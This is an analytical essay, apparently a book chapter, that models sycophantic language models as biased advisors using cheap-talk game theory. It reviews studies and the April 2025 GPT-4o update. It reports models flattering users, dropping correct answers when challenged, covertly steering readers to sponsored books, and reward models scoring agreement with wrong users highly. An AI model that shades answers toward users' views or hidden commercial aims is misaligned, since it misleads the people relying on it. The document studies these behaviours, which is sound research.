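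In the benchmark, the simulated listener removed the advisor's bias almost completely. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people can do the same. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to one of five language models. In most versions, the models had instructions to persuade readers to take a sponsored book.

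| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Promoted books correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

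(The last column is the average share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were. It counts readers who noticed no bias as zero.)

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, so most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote. The warning and the label reduced that influence by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less effective, but it still led about twice as many readers to a sponsored book as the search engine did.

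It is less clear that the readers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, whereas a sponsored flight at twice the price would have cost the buyer more. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, readers whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as other readers. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

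## Is a sycophantic language model a biased advisor in this sense?

The assistants that recommended sponsored flights had a stake because a company wrote one into their instructions. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, yet they tend to shift their answers away from the evidence and towards what the user already thinks, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This resembles a bias whose direction depends on the user's view, pulling answers up when that view is too high and down when it is too low. An advisor with such a bias can often say credibly on which side of the user's view the truth lies, and is vaguest when the truth is close to that view. It is less clear that the theory applies to a trained model at all, because the model may have habits rather than aims, and its makers settle how it behaves before any user speaks to it.

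### How approval enters training

Developers first train a language model on text and on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model* or preference model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

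The last stage can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters prefer the agreeable one 53 times in 100. The reward model will score it slightly higher, and an assistant that simply maximises its score will give the agreeable answer every time. (Developers usually limit how far this stage can move the assistant, which weakens the effect.)

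Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd-workers. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

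P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if the first answer has more of the feature, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are equal. The αs are the weights, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of new comparisons correctly, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data did. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

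All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. In one test, the user asked for comments on an argument and said she really liked or really disliked it. The comments were warmer when she said she liked it, even though the argument was the same. This test for pleasing follows from the reputation models. In another test, the user replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

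To see how the reward model contributed to sycophancy, the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to select answers. As they selected more strongly for high scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the chosen answers were less truthful than those picked after prompting the same reward model to value the truth. They concluded that approval explains only part of the behaviour.

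Newer evidence makes the raters look less fond of flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
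| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred to see such users challenged. Raters' preferences therefore depend on who they are and what the task asks of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of users who are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on their ratings may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

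The reward models themselves are clearly at fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They kept only questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score when the user expressed no opinion. Then they added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
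|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

A perfect reward model would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. An assistant trained against any of these reward models would sometimes get a higher reward for repeating the user's mistake than for correcting it, on questions where the reward model could distinguish the mistake from the correct answer.

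Language models now often do the rating, following written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that either stressed or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria stressed the value than when they played it down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that the criteria can make a model more sycophantic but doesn't show that this is common.

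### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

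The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on whether users gave ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. Users' approval can hardly reveal sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to give answers that people like.

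The reputation models help explain why a thumbs-up is a poor reward. In the example with two funds, the advisor stayed honest only if the truth came out about a third of the time. A user usually rates an answer before she can find out whether it was right. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the reputation models, this would mean that the truth came out more often before anyone scored the advice. But a user can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that she never has reason to check.

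Sycophancy is also difficult to remove after training. Fein and colleagues tried to remove several faults from reward models without retraining them. To correct a preference about length, for example, they found the average difference between a model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. This worked reasonably well for length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of the options. For sycophancy, the method could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or doing other damage. A user's opinion is often good evidence about the answer, so a reward model that ignored it would score some answers less accurately.

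Bhattacharjee and colleagues would instead change the data. They would recruit more representative raters, then reweight the comparisons so that they don't favour agreement when users need correcting. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when users like the model.

### When agreement counts as bias

A model should agree with a user who is right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself establish a bias. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways that researchers measure sycophancy, including giving the user an invented biography and asking the model whether it is sure. The word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval, but none of the studies they reviewed asked people how they perceived the answers. Some tests may also count ordinary tailoring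 as flattery, since a doctoral student and a child should get different explanations. Batzner and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't ask people about their perceptions should use a plainer name, such as "agreeableness bias".

For the theory of advice, not having asked the users matters less than not knowing what is true. Measuring an advisor's bias requires knowing which action is best for the listener, which is separate from whether she enjoyed the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to measuring a bias because they count agreement only where the user's claim calls for correction. They did not ask the users either. Their judge is a language model, which matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

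They used this stricter measure to test 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before her message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was not the user's, while long neutral analysis lowered it slightly. Part of the effect is therefore a general tendency to agree more when the context is personal, rather than a pull towards the user's own views.

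Repeated questioning, which is common when models work on long tasks, can also lead a model to abandon correct answers. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and then contradicted every judgement, right or wrong, so the contradictions contained no information about the reviews. Average accuracy fell from 60.4 to 54.2 per cent. The models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4 per cent of trials and corrected a wrong one in about 6 per cent. These rates imply a fall of about 13 points, twice the reported one, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although all six models got worse. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and people do little better than chance at judging reviews.

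### A pull towards the user's own view

To put such an advisor into the theory, suppose a client asks what share of her savings to invest in a fund and mentions that she is thinking of half. Her *leaning*, written x, is 1/2. As before, the best share for her, the state, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and both parties have squared losses. The advisor wants her to invest

(1 − s) · state + s · x,

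where s measures how strongly he wants to please her. If s is 0, he wants what is best for her. If s is 1, he wants her to do what she was going to do anyway. With s = 1/4, he wants her to invest 0.8 when 0.9 is best, and 0.2 when 0.1 is best.

His bias in state t is the share he wants minus the best share, or s(1/2 − t). It is positive when the best share is below her leaning, negative when it is above, and zero when they are equal. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls this an *inward* bias and studies the same example in different notation. The broker who wanted his client to invest more in good funds and less in bad ones had the opposite bias, and in his case the number of cells had no limit.

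An advisor with a constant bias b was indifferent at a boundary between two cells if the upper cell was 4b longer than the lower one. The same argument works here if we use his bias at that boundary:

L_{i+1} = L_i + 4s(1/2 − t_i).

With two cells, a boundary at 1/2 satisfies the rule, because his bias there is zero and the cells are equally long. He tells her whether the best share is above or below her own figure, and she invests 0.75 or 0.25. For every s below 1, he wants her to invest less than half whenever the best share is less than half, so he never gains by naming the wrong side. Even with s = 0.9, an advisor who sees that the best share is 0.30 wants her to invest 0.48, which is slightly closer to 0.25 than to 0.75.

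This one answer cuts her expected loss by three quarters, from 0.0833 to 0.0208. The flatterer with s = 0.9 can tell her which way she is wrong despite a bias of up to 0.45 at the extremes, while a broker who always wants her to invest 0.25 too much can tell her nothing.

Three cells are harder to sustain. Let the outer cells each have length t, so that the middle one has length 1 − 2t. At the lower boundary the rule requires

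(1 − 2t) − t = 4s(1/2 − t), and so t = (1 − 2s)/(3 − 4s).

This gives a length between 0 and 1/2 only if s is below 1/2. At s = 1/4, t is also 1/4, and the advice looks like this:

| The best share is between | Length of the cell | In words | She invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 | "Much less than you think" | 0.125 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 | "About what you think" | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 1 | 0.25 | "Much more than you think" | 0.875 |

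This advisor's advice is vaguest near the user's own view. If he sees 0.30, he wants her to invest 0.35, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.125, so he tells her that she is about right. She will hear this half the time, and it means only that she is wrong by no more than a quarter of her savings. A report that she is far off is more precise, and she can believe it because he would rather not have made it.

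(At exactly s = 1/4, the outer cells can have any two lengths that add up to 1/2. Just below that value, only equal ones work. With s = 0.2, the three lengths are about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27.)

An equilibrium with more cells can be worse, unlike with a constant bias. At s = 0.4, the three cells have lengths of about 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, and her expected loss is 0.031. Her expected loss would be 0.021 if he told her only which side of her view the truth was on.

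The result for two cells also shows only that such advice *can* be credible. Gordon asks whether an equilibrium would recover from a small mistake if each party kept adjusting to what the other did last. Suppose s = 0.75 and the boundary moves by mistake from 0.50 to 0.45. She then invests 0.225 or 0.725, whose midpoint is 0.475. The advisor wants that amount in state 0.40, so he moves the boundary there. The next two rounds move it to 0.30 and 0.10, and then one report covers every state. Each round multiplies the boundary's distance from 1/2 by 1/(2(1 − s)), which is more than 1 when s is above 1/2.

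Gordon finds that in symmetric games like this one, the only stable equilibrium generally has one cell fewer than the maximum. That equilibrium is "above or below your view" when s is between 1/4 and 1/2, and babbling when s is between 1/2 and 1.

A strong flatterer has his own reason to prefer babbling. If V is the variance of her investments, which rises as she learns more, his expected loss is

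(1 − s)²/12 − (1 − 2s)V.

The advisor gains by informing the investor when s is below 1/2 and loses when it is above 1/2. At s = 0.75, telling her whether the amount she has in mind is too high or too low raises his expected loss from 0.0052 to 0.0365, because without advice she would invest exactly that amount, one half. He still answers truthfully in the two-cell equilibrium because she interprets anything he says, even an evasion, as one of the two reports.

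Melumad and Shibano (1991) found this conflict more generally in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*. When the two parties disagree enough, communication helps the decision-maker and hurts the informed party, which may be why some people try to avoid being consulted. But with a constant bias, before the state was known, both parties preferred more information.

All of this assumes that her leaning is in the middle of the range. If she leaned towards investing 0.8 for no good reason, even two cells would require s to be below 0.3125. A user with an extreme and unfounded opinion can therefore learn nothing from an advisor who would have told a moderate user something useful.

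### Aims or habits

The advisor in this model knows how the client will respond and chooses his words accordingly, but a language model may agree with her simply because training rewarded agreement. Hasani Balyani and colleagues draw a similar distinction, concluding that the language models that named the correct intervals after a hint were able to play the equilibrium but not inclined to.

A language model that shaded its answers out of habit might report (1 − s) · state + s · x. With s = 1/4 and x = 0.5, it would report 0.8 when the best share was 0.9, and a client who knew the habit could work back to 0.9. Cells arise only because an advisor would exploit a listener who corrected for the shading in this way. But a habit of telling people that their plan sounds about right also destroys information, even without any strategy. The leaning model therefore predicts vague praise near the user's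 own view, but a mere habit would produce it too.

The case that a sycophantic model has aims is stronger if we treat the model and its training together as the advisor. A fixed model can't respond when users start to discount its praise, but training could make the next version praise more strongly if users had begun to give a thumbs-up only to stronger praise. Over several updates, the exaggeration could escalate as it does for Calvano and colleagues' learning advisor. Nobody has yet shown that users' ratings change like this.

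The motives also differ. Crawford and Sobel's advisor wants a certain action, whereas raters reward the language model for answers they like, so it is more like Prendergast's yes-men. The two motives coincide when the user likes advice that lets her do what she had planned, and the leaning model assumes that they do.

### Does the user know the bias?

A user knows her own leaning but, unlike the listener in the theory, she doesn't know how strongly her advisor is pulled toward it (s). If she is leaning toward a share of 0.5 and the assistant suggests 0.8, the best share is 0.8 if s is 0, 0.9 if s is 0.25, and 1 if s is 0.4. The strength of the pull varies between models, as it does between the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, and within one model it can rise when a profile of the user is present. It can also change suddenly and without notice. OpenAI did not announce the April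 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

The user may not know what leaning the model attributes to her. An assistant that remembers past conversations can guess her opinion on a question even when she has been careful not to reveal it. She then can't tell whether its answer is independent of her views. A buyer who doesn't know her salesman's commissions is in a similar position, and in some cases she can learn nothing from his recommendations.

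### Cheap talk or commitment?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat a model's advice as cheap talk, because the model responds after seeing the relevant information and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Alternatively, the company can be seen as committing to a fixed rule, because it finishes training the model before it sees anyone's question, and the same rule then determines the answers every user gets. This resembles the prosecutor who designed his investigation in advance, and Collina and colleagues model competing AI companies this way.

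Training fixes the rule in advance, but this makes no difference unless users know what the rule is. Users who can't observe the rule respond to each message according to what they *believe* the rule to be, so changing the rule does not change their responses. A company that wanted the outcomes our flatterer wants would then do best by choosing, for each state, the message that produced the response it most prefers. An advisor without commitment chooses the same way, so unobserved commitment leads to the same equilibria as cheap talk.

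In the leaning model, the difference is large and depends on s. An advisor whose rule is visible chooses how much she learns, and by the formula for his loss he wants her to learn everything when s is below 1/2 and nothing when it is above. The table compares this with the equilibrium of cheap talk that is best for her:

| What users can see | s = 0.25 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| They can't observe the rule | Three cells; her loss is 0.0130 | Two cells; her loss is 0.0208 |
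| They can observe the rule | Full revelation; her loss is 0 | No information; her loss is 0.0833 |

If the client can see the advisor's rule, a mild flatterer becomes honest, because he can no longer mislead her and vagueness only hurts him. A strong flatterer would use the visible rule to promise never to contradict her. By Gordon's test of stability, she would probably learn nothing from him whether or not she could see the rule. But a client who saw that promise might go to another advisor, and Collina and colleagues rely on this kind of pressure.

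For most users the cheap-talk reading seems closer. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. The update departed from it, and the company did not catch this in its own tests, so a user had little chance of knowing in advance what rule the model followed. She could learn something about the rule afterwards, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. If a model stays the same for months, users may partly learn its rule from published tests and long experience. The model would then be more like the central bank that only sometimes follows its official procedure.

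A company could also commit to less than a full rule. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022), the advisor publicly commits to how he will learn about the state, but he sees the result in private and may then say what he likes. Similarly, a company could let users verify what information reaches the model without proving anything about how the model answers. For example, it could keep stored profiles and past conversations out of the model's input on request. The model can't shade its advice towards the user's leaning if nothing in its input reveals that leaning.

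## Can a listener who knows about the flattery correct for it?

Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 0.6 chance of being true. She tells a language model that she believes it and asks for an opinion. Half the time the model simply agrees with her. The other half it answers impartially, and those answers are right 90 per cent of the time. If she knows all this, she can use Bayes' rule to work out how much its answer should change her estimate.

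If the claim is true, the model agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the claim is false, it agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After it agrees, her belief should therefore be

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.72.

A naive listener, who assumes the model is impartial, would use 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.95 and 0.55 and get 0.93.

If the model disagrees, both listeners should lower their belief to 0.14. It disagrees only when it is answering impartially, so its disagreement is as informative as that of a model that never flatters, and listeners need to discount only its agreement.

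The discount corrects the informed listener's confidence but can't recover the information lost to flattery. If she acts on whichever answer seems more likely, she will be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without advice and 90 per cent with an impartial model. The naive listener makes the same choices, so she is right just as often, but her overconfidence hurts her when a decision requires more certainty. If an operation is worth having only when a diagnosis is at least 85 per cent likely, the naive listener will have it because she puts the likelihood at 93 per cent, while the informed listener will wait.

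An informed listener can't expect the model to move her belief in any particular direction. She expects it to agree 79 per cent of the time, which would raise her belief from 0.6 to 0.72, and otherwise to disagree, which would lower it to 0.14. The weighted average of those two results is still 0.6, whereas the naive listener's belief rises to 0.77 on average. Statisticians use the term "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" for designing an experiment that is certain to move a belief one way. *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning* (1996) gives conditions under which a Bayesian investigator cannot do this.

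In practice, she won't know how often the model flatters, but this matters little for a single answer. If she thinks it equally likely that the model agrees automatically 20 per cent or 80 per cent of the time, her belief after it agrees is still 0.72. She also learns about the model from its answer. If it agrees, the chance that it is the 80 per cent flatterer rises from 0.5 to 0.58, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.2. Over a long conversation, she might find out which kind of advisor she has.

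### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such conversations to explain why some people become certain of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot for a long time. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of this.

In the model, one of two hypotheses is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. The user starts with even odds. Each round has four steps:

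1. The user states an opinion. She voices each hypothesis as often as she believes it, so at 70 per cent belief in the falsehood she voices it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
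4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user's belief in the falsehood ever reached 99 per cent.

A naive user multiplies her odds on a side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each time she hears a fact that favours it. She becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than for the truth. If the bot is impartial, her chance of ever getting there is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. If the bot is always sycophantic, half of all naive users end up certain of the falsehood, because the bot only repeats what they have told it. Even at π = 0.1, the share of users who became certain of the falsehood was significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

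The user's growing conviction affects what she hears next. Once she is almost sure of the falsehood, she voices it nearly every time, and the bot supports it with probability 0.4 + 0.6π. This is more than half when π is above 1/6, so her mistake then tends to reinforce itself. To isolate this effect, Chandra and colleagues tried a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of her opinion. It also misled some naive users, but at every value of π above zero it misled fewer than the sycophantic bot did.

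They then tested two remedies: a bot that can only choose between true facts, and an informed user who knows exactly how the bot works except for π. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her beliefs about π and the hypotheses together.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Rate rises with π, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Much lower; above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then falls |
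| Bot selects true facts | Lower than with inventions, but still rises with π | Lower than for naive users, but rises with π and is above the baseline from 0.2 |

On average, informed users learned how sycophantic their bot was. When π was high, they stopped paying attention to the bot and stayed close to even odds, so they were protected from the flattery but learned nothing about vaccines. When π was low, they moved towards the truth.

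### Selected truths are harder to see through

Restricting the bot to true facts helps the naive user, but a bot that selects true facts misleads the informed user more than one that invents them. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection leaves fainter statistical traces, which their model quantifies.

Suppose the bot is always sycophantic and the user voices the falsehood. A bot that can invent facts will support her every time, so she will soon notice the flattery. A bot limited to true facts can support her only when at least one of the two facts favours the falsehood, which happens 64 per cent of the time. An impartial bot would support the falsehood 60 per cent of the time if it were in fact true, so she would need a very long conversation to tell the two bots apart.

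The listener could find out much faster whether the bot is sycophantic if she voiced the other hypothesis. A sycophantic bot would then support her 84 per cent of the time, whereas an impartial bot would do so only 40 per cent of the time if the falsehood were true. But she voices the other hypothesis less often as she becomes more convinced of the falsehood, which is when she most needs the test.

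She also has good reason to keep listening. A supporting fact from a bot that always invents its facts gives her no evidence, but a supporting fact from a bot that selects true ones should still multiply her odds by 0.84/0.64 = 1.31, compared with 1.5 if the bot were impartial. Her beliefs therefore keep changing, and an unlucky run of facts can move them away from the truth.

### How often can a well-informed listener be fooled?

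The paper's title says that delusional spiralling happens "even in ideal Bayesians". This is true of both kinds of user, but a simple argument shows that there is a limit to how often it can happen to the informed user.

Return to the user who puts her claim at 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and suppose that the claim is false. The model agrees with probability 0.55, which multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.55. It disagrees with probability 0.45, which multiplies them by 0.05/0.45. The average multiplier is

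0.55 × (0.95/0.55) + 0.45 × (0.05/0.45) = 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

The same cancellation happens whatever strategy the advisor uses, as long as the listener knows that strategy. When a claim is false, the advice may raise or lower her odds that it is true, but on average her odds after hearing the advice equal her odds before.

Suppose many listeners start with even odds on a falsehood, and each stops as soon as her odds reach 99 to 1, which is 99 per cent belief. Their average odds are still 1. If a share q of them ever stop, those listeners contribute at least 99q to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero because odds are never negative. So q is at most 1/99, or about 1 per cent, however long the conversation lasts. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*.

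A listener who doesn't know π works out her probabilities by averaging over the values she considers possible, so for her the limit applies to the average rate. The rate at one value of π can be higher than 1/99 if it is lower at others.

Chandra and colleagues' informed user meets these conditions, so on average at most about 101 in every 10,000 of their simulated conversations should cross the line, allowing for chance and the gaps between the values of π. Their results fit this limit. The rates for informed users are so much lower that the chart shows them on a different scale, and those for the inventing bot rise at moderate values of π and fall at high ones. With 10,000 conversations at each value, even a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent would be statistically significant, so "significantly above the baseline" can mean a very small difference.

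For comparison, a user who knows that her bot is impartial has about a 0.8 per cent chance of ever crossing the same line. The paper's dramatic results come from naive users, who reason correctly from a false belief about their advisor. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a product has a billion users.

The limit is also much looser for someone who already leans towards the falsehood, or who will act on it with less than 99 per cent confidence:

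| Initial belief in the falsehood | Limit for ever reaching 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 44% | 21% | 4% |

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to the example of a prosecutor who wins convictions even though the judge knows his method. He gets 3/7 of innocent defendants convicted, the maximum the inequality allows. If the judge required 99 per cent certainty, the prosecutor could get far fewer of them convicted.

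Real users may do worse than the limit suggests for two further reasons. First, they may expect the wrong amount of flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that put π at roughly 50 to 70 per cent for leading models, so a user who assumed 10 per cent would discount the advice far too little. Second, users may enjoy the flattery. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds a liking for flattery to a model of this kind and finds that the user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

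### Examples that always fit

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a naive user who wants to find the pattern behind some observations. She tells a chatbot her hypothesis and asks for more examples. An impartial chatbot would draw them from the process that produced the observations, and she would gradually approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws them from the process that would exist if her hypothesis were right, and she treats them as independent evidence.

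Suppose 100 users have seen the same data, and each should believe hypothesis A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Sixty of them propose A and forty propose B. If they stick to their proposals, each keeps getting examples that fit, until 60 are sure of A and 40 are sure of B, whichever hypothesis is true. The group's average belief in A is still 0.6, so the users have become certain without learning anything.

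The examples alone give the user no reason for suspicion, because across all the hypotheses she might have proposed, they occur exactly as often as her beliefs predict. She could detect the flattery only by noticing that the examples always match what she has just said.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online for a version of Peter Wason's rule-discovery task from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the chatbot, GPT-5.1, showed them another sequence. There were three rounds, so the chatbot supplied only two new sequences. The researchers varied its instructions:

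| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

(The percentages cover the 504 people who gave a final guess. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8 per cent found the rule.)

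All the sequences followed the true rule, so this chatbot resembled the bot that misleads by selecting true facts. It had no instructions on how to choose sequences, but people who saw its choices were surer of their guesses and less likely to find the rule than people who saw random sequences. About 70 per cent of the random group still missed the rule, so the random sequences helped mostly by showing people that their guesses were wrong.

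Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The difference in discovery rates between sequences chosen to fit people's guesses and sequences chosen to contradict them could be due to chance. The uninstructed chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths also found it statistically equivalent to the chatbot told to fit people's guesses, but the margin for equivalence was about 12 percentage points, which is larger than either chatbot's discovery rate. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group whose sequences fitted their guesses.

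The results also don't show that the chatbot was trying to please anyone. As Batista and Griffiths point out, it may have treated the user's guess as a request for examples that fit it, or continued the pattern in the conversation. The effect on the user's beliefs is the same if she takes the examples as independent evidence.

### Do users notice?

Nobody had warned these participants, but some users work out for themselves that a chatbot is flattering them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Some people had noticed stock phrases of praise. Others ran tests, such as proposing a business idea they knew was bad, pretending to be somebody else, or putting the same question to another model. Several had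 seen the model reverse its answer when they rephrased the question.

These tests change what the user seems to want without changing the facts, as does voicing the other hypothesis in Chandra and colleagues' model. But the study can't show what share of users notice flattery, because people who never notice it have no reason to post about it.

Noticing the praise may also give a false sense of security. One user described skipping the compliments and going straight to the content, but this doesn't help if the model has tailored the content to suit her too. People who suspect flattery also don't always discount what they hear. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. They also cite studies in which some users who detected flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

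A warning label seems to have a similarly limited effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI system. A warning that the system might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or on their willingness to repair the conflict. An ideal listener who trusted an advisor less would also give its agreement less weight. The label doesn't say how often the system flatters, so users couldn't have known how much to discount its agreement, but that doesn't explain why they didn't reliably discount it at all.

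### Asking so that the model can't tell

If people find it hard to discount flattery after hearing it, they might do better to reveal less of what they already believe when they ask the model a question. One Reddit user studied by Noshin and colleagues recommended asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that a banana made you feel unwell and asking whether it is an allergen.

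Small changes of wording can have large effects. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 language models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. Both options were always reasonable, and he tested each of them in turn, so a model's own preferences cancelled out. The models had to answer yes or no. The table gives the average share of yes answers:

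| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with a user who ended on a hesitant "maybe?" than with one who ended on a confident "right?". Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can consistently agree that each of two names is *maybe* the better choice. But the gap was still about 21 points when the question was whether to go with Luna, where this is less of a problem.

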